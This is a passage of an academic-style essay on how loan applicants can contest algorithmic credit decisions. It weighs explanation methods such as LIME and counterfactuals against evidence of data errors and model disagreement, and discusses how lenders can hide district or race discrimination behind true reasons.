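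Freiesleben and colleagues reach a related conclusion by asking what should persuade a lender to reverse a decision. Suppose a LIME chart shows that requesting a larger loan would have improved an applicant's chances. That is absurd, so the model probably makes errors for some people like this applicant, but this refusal may still have been right. Freiesleben and colleagues prove that counterfactuals and Anchors rules have a similar limit, even when the reader's intuitions are correct.

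One proposal is to look for three kinds of evidence that bear on the individual decision. The first is a data error whose correction would change the result. The second is a relevant fact that the model did not use, such as the dated drafts of a student flagged by cheating-detection software. The third is disagreement between equally good models. If a lender trains 20 such models and 13 reject an applicant while 7 approve, then either the 13 or the 7 are wrong, so a model picked at random has at least a 35% chance of being wrong about this person. Non-specialists can understand this count, although a specialist has to train the models.

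To catch errors in the data, Huang and Grote recommend showing people their records, which is simpler than any explanation. In their example, a bank refuses a mortgage because it has the wrong ratio of debt to income on file. The applicant's record would reveal the mistake directly, while a counterfactual explanation would reveal it only if it included that ratio. They also suggest letting refused applicants test a limited number of changes to their own file, with help from a case worker. The limit is needed because unlimited queries could expose the model or other people's data.

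An auditor can check most of these arrangements without technical help by asking whether applicants can see their data, submit further facts and have someone review the result. Stewart's court cases also fit the argument, since challengers with evidence usually won whether or not they had received a good explanation.

### How discrimination can survive both

Most loan applicants have some weakness in their file, so a lender that wants to refuse someone can usually find a true reason. Suppose a lender's policy allows it to refuse anyone whose debts exceed 40% of income, and it uses this rule to refuse 100 applicants from one district. Each refusal letter cites a true fact and a real rule, and the conclusion follows. But if the lender approves people with the same debts from other districts, it refused these applicants because of their district. The letters don't show this, so an auditor has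 to look at the approved files or rerun the lender's model with the district changed.

Górski could reply that a proper justification must also show that the lender applied its rule equally. That requirement is reasonable, but to check it, the auditor would have to compare the stated rule with the lender's actual decisions, which is again a test of faithfulness.

Evidence of individual errors has the same weakness. Freiesleben and colleagues deliberately leave discrimination aside, though they accept that models can learn it from historical data. If all 20 retrained models learned from the same biased lending record, all 20 may reject an applicant whose data are correct and who has no further facts to offer. None of the three kinds of evidence would then give that applicant grounds for a challenge.

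Huang and Grote offer a better standard for such cases. They argue that an applicant who would have been accepted had they been of a different race, with everything else the same, should be able to contest the decision, even if race wasn't the main reason for it. A notice could accurately list the main reasons without including race, and a justification wouldn't need to mention it, but a counterfactual test could still detect its effect. Many lenders' files don't record race, so the auditor would have to change the inputs that reveal it, such as name and address, at the same time.
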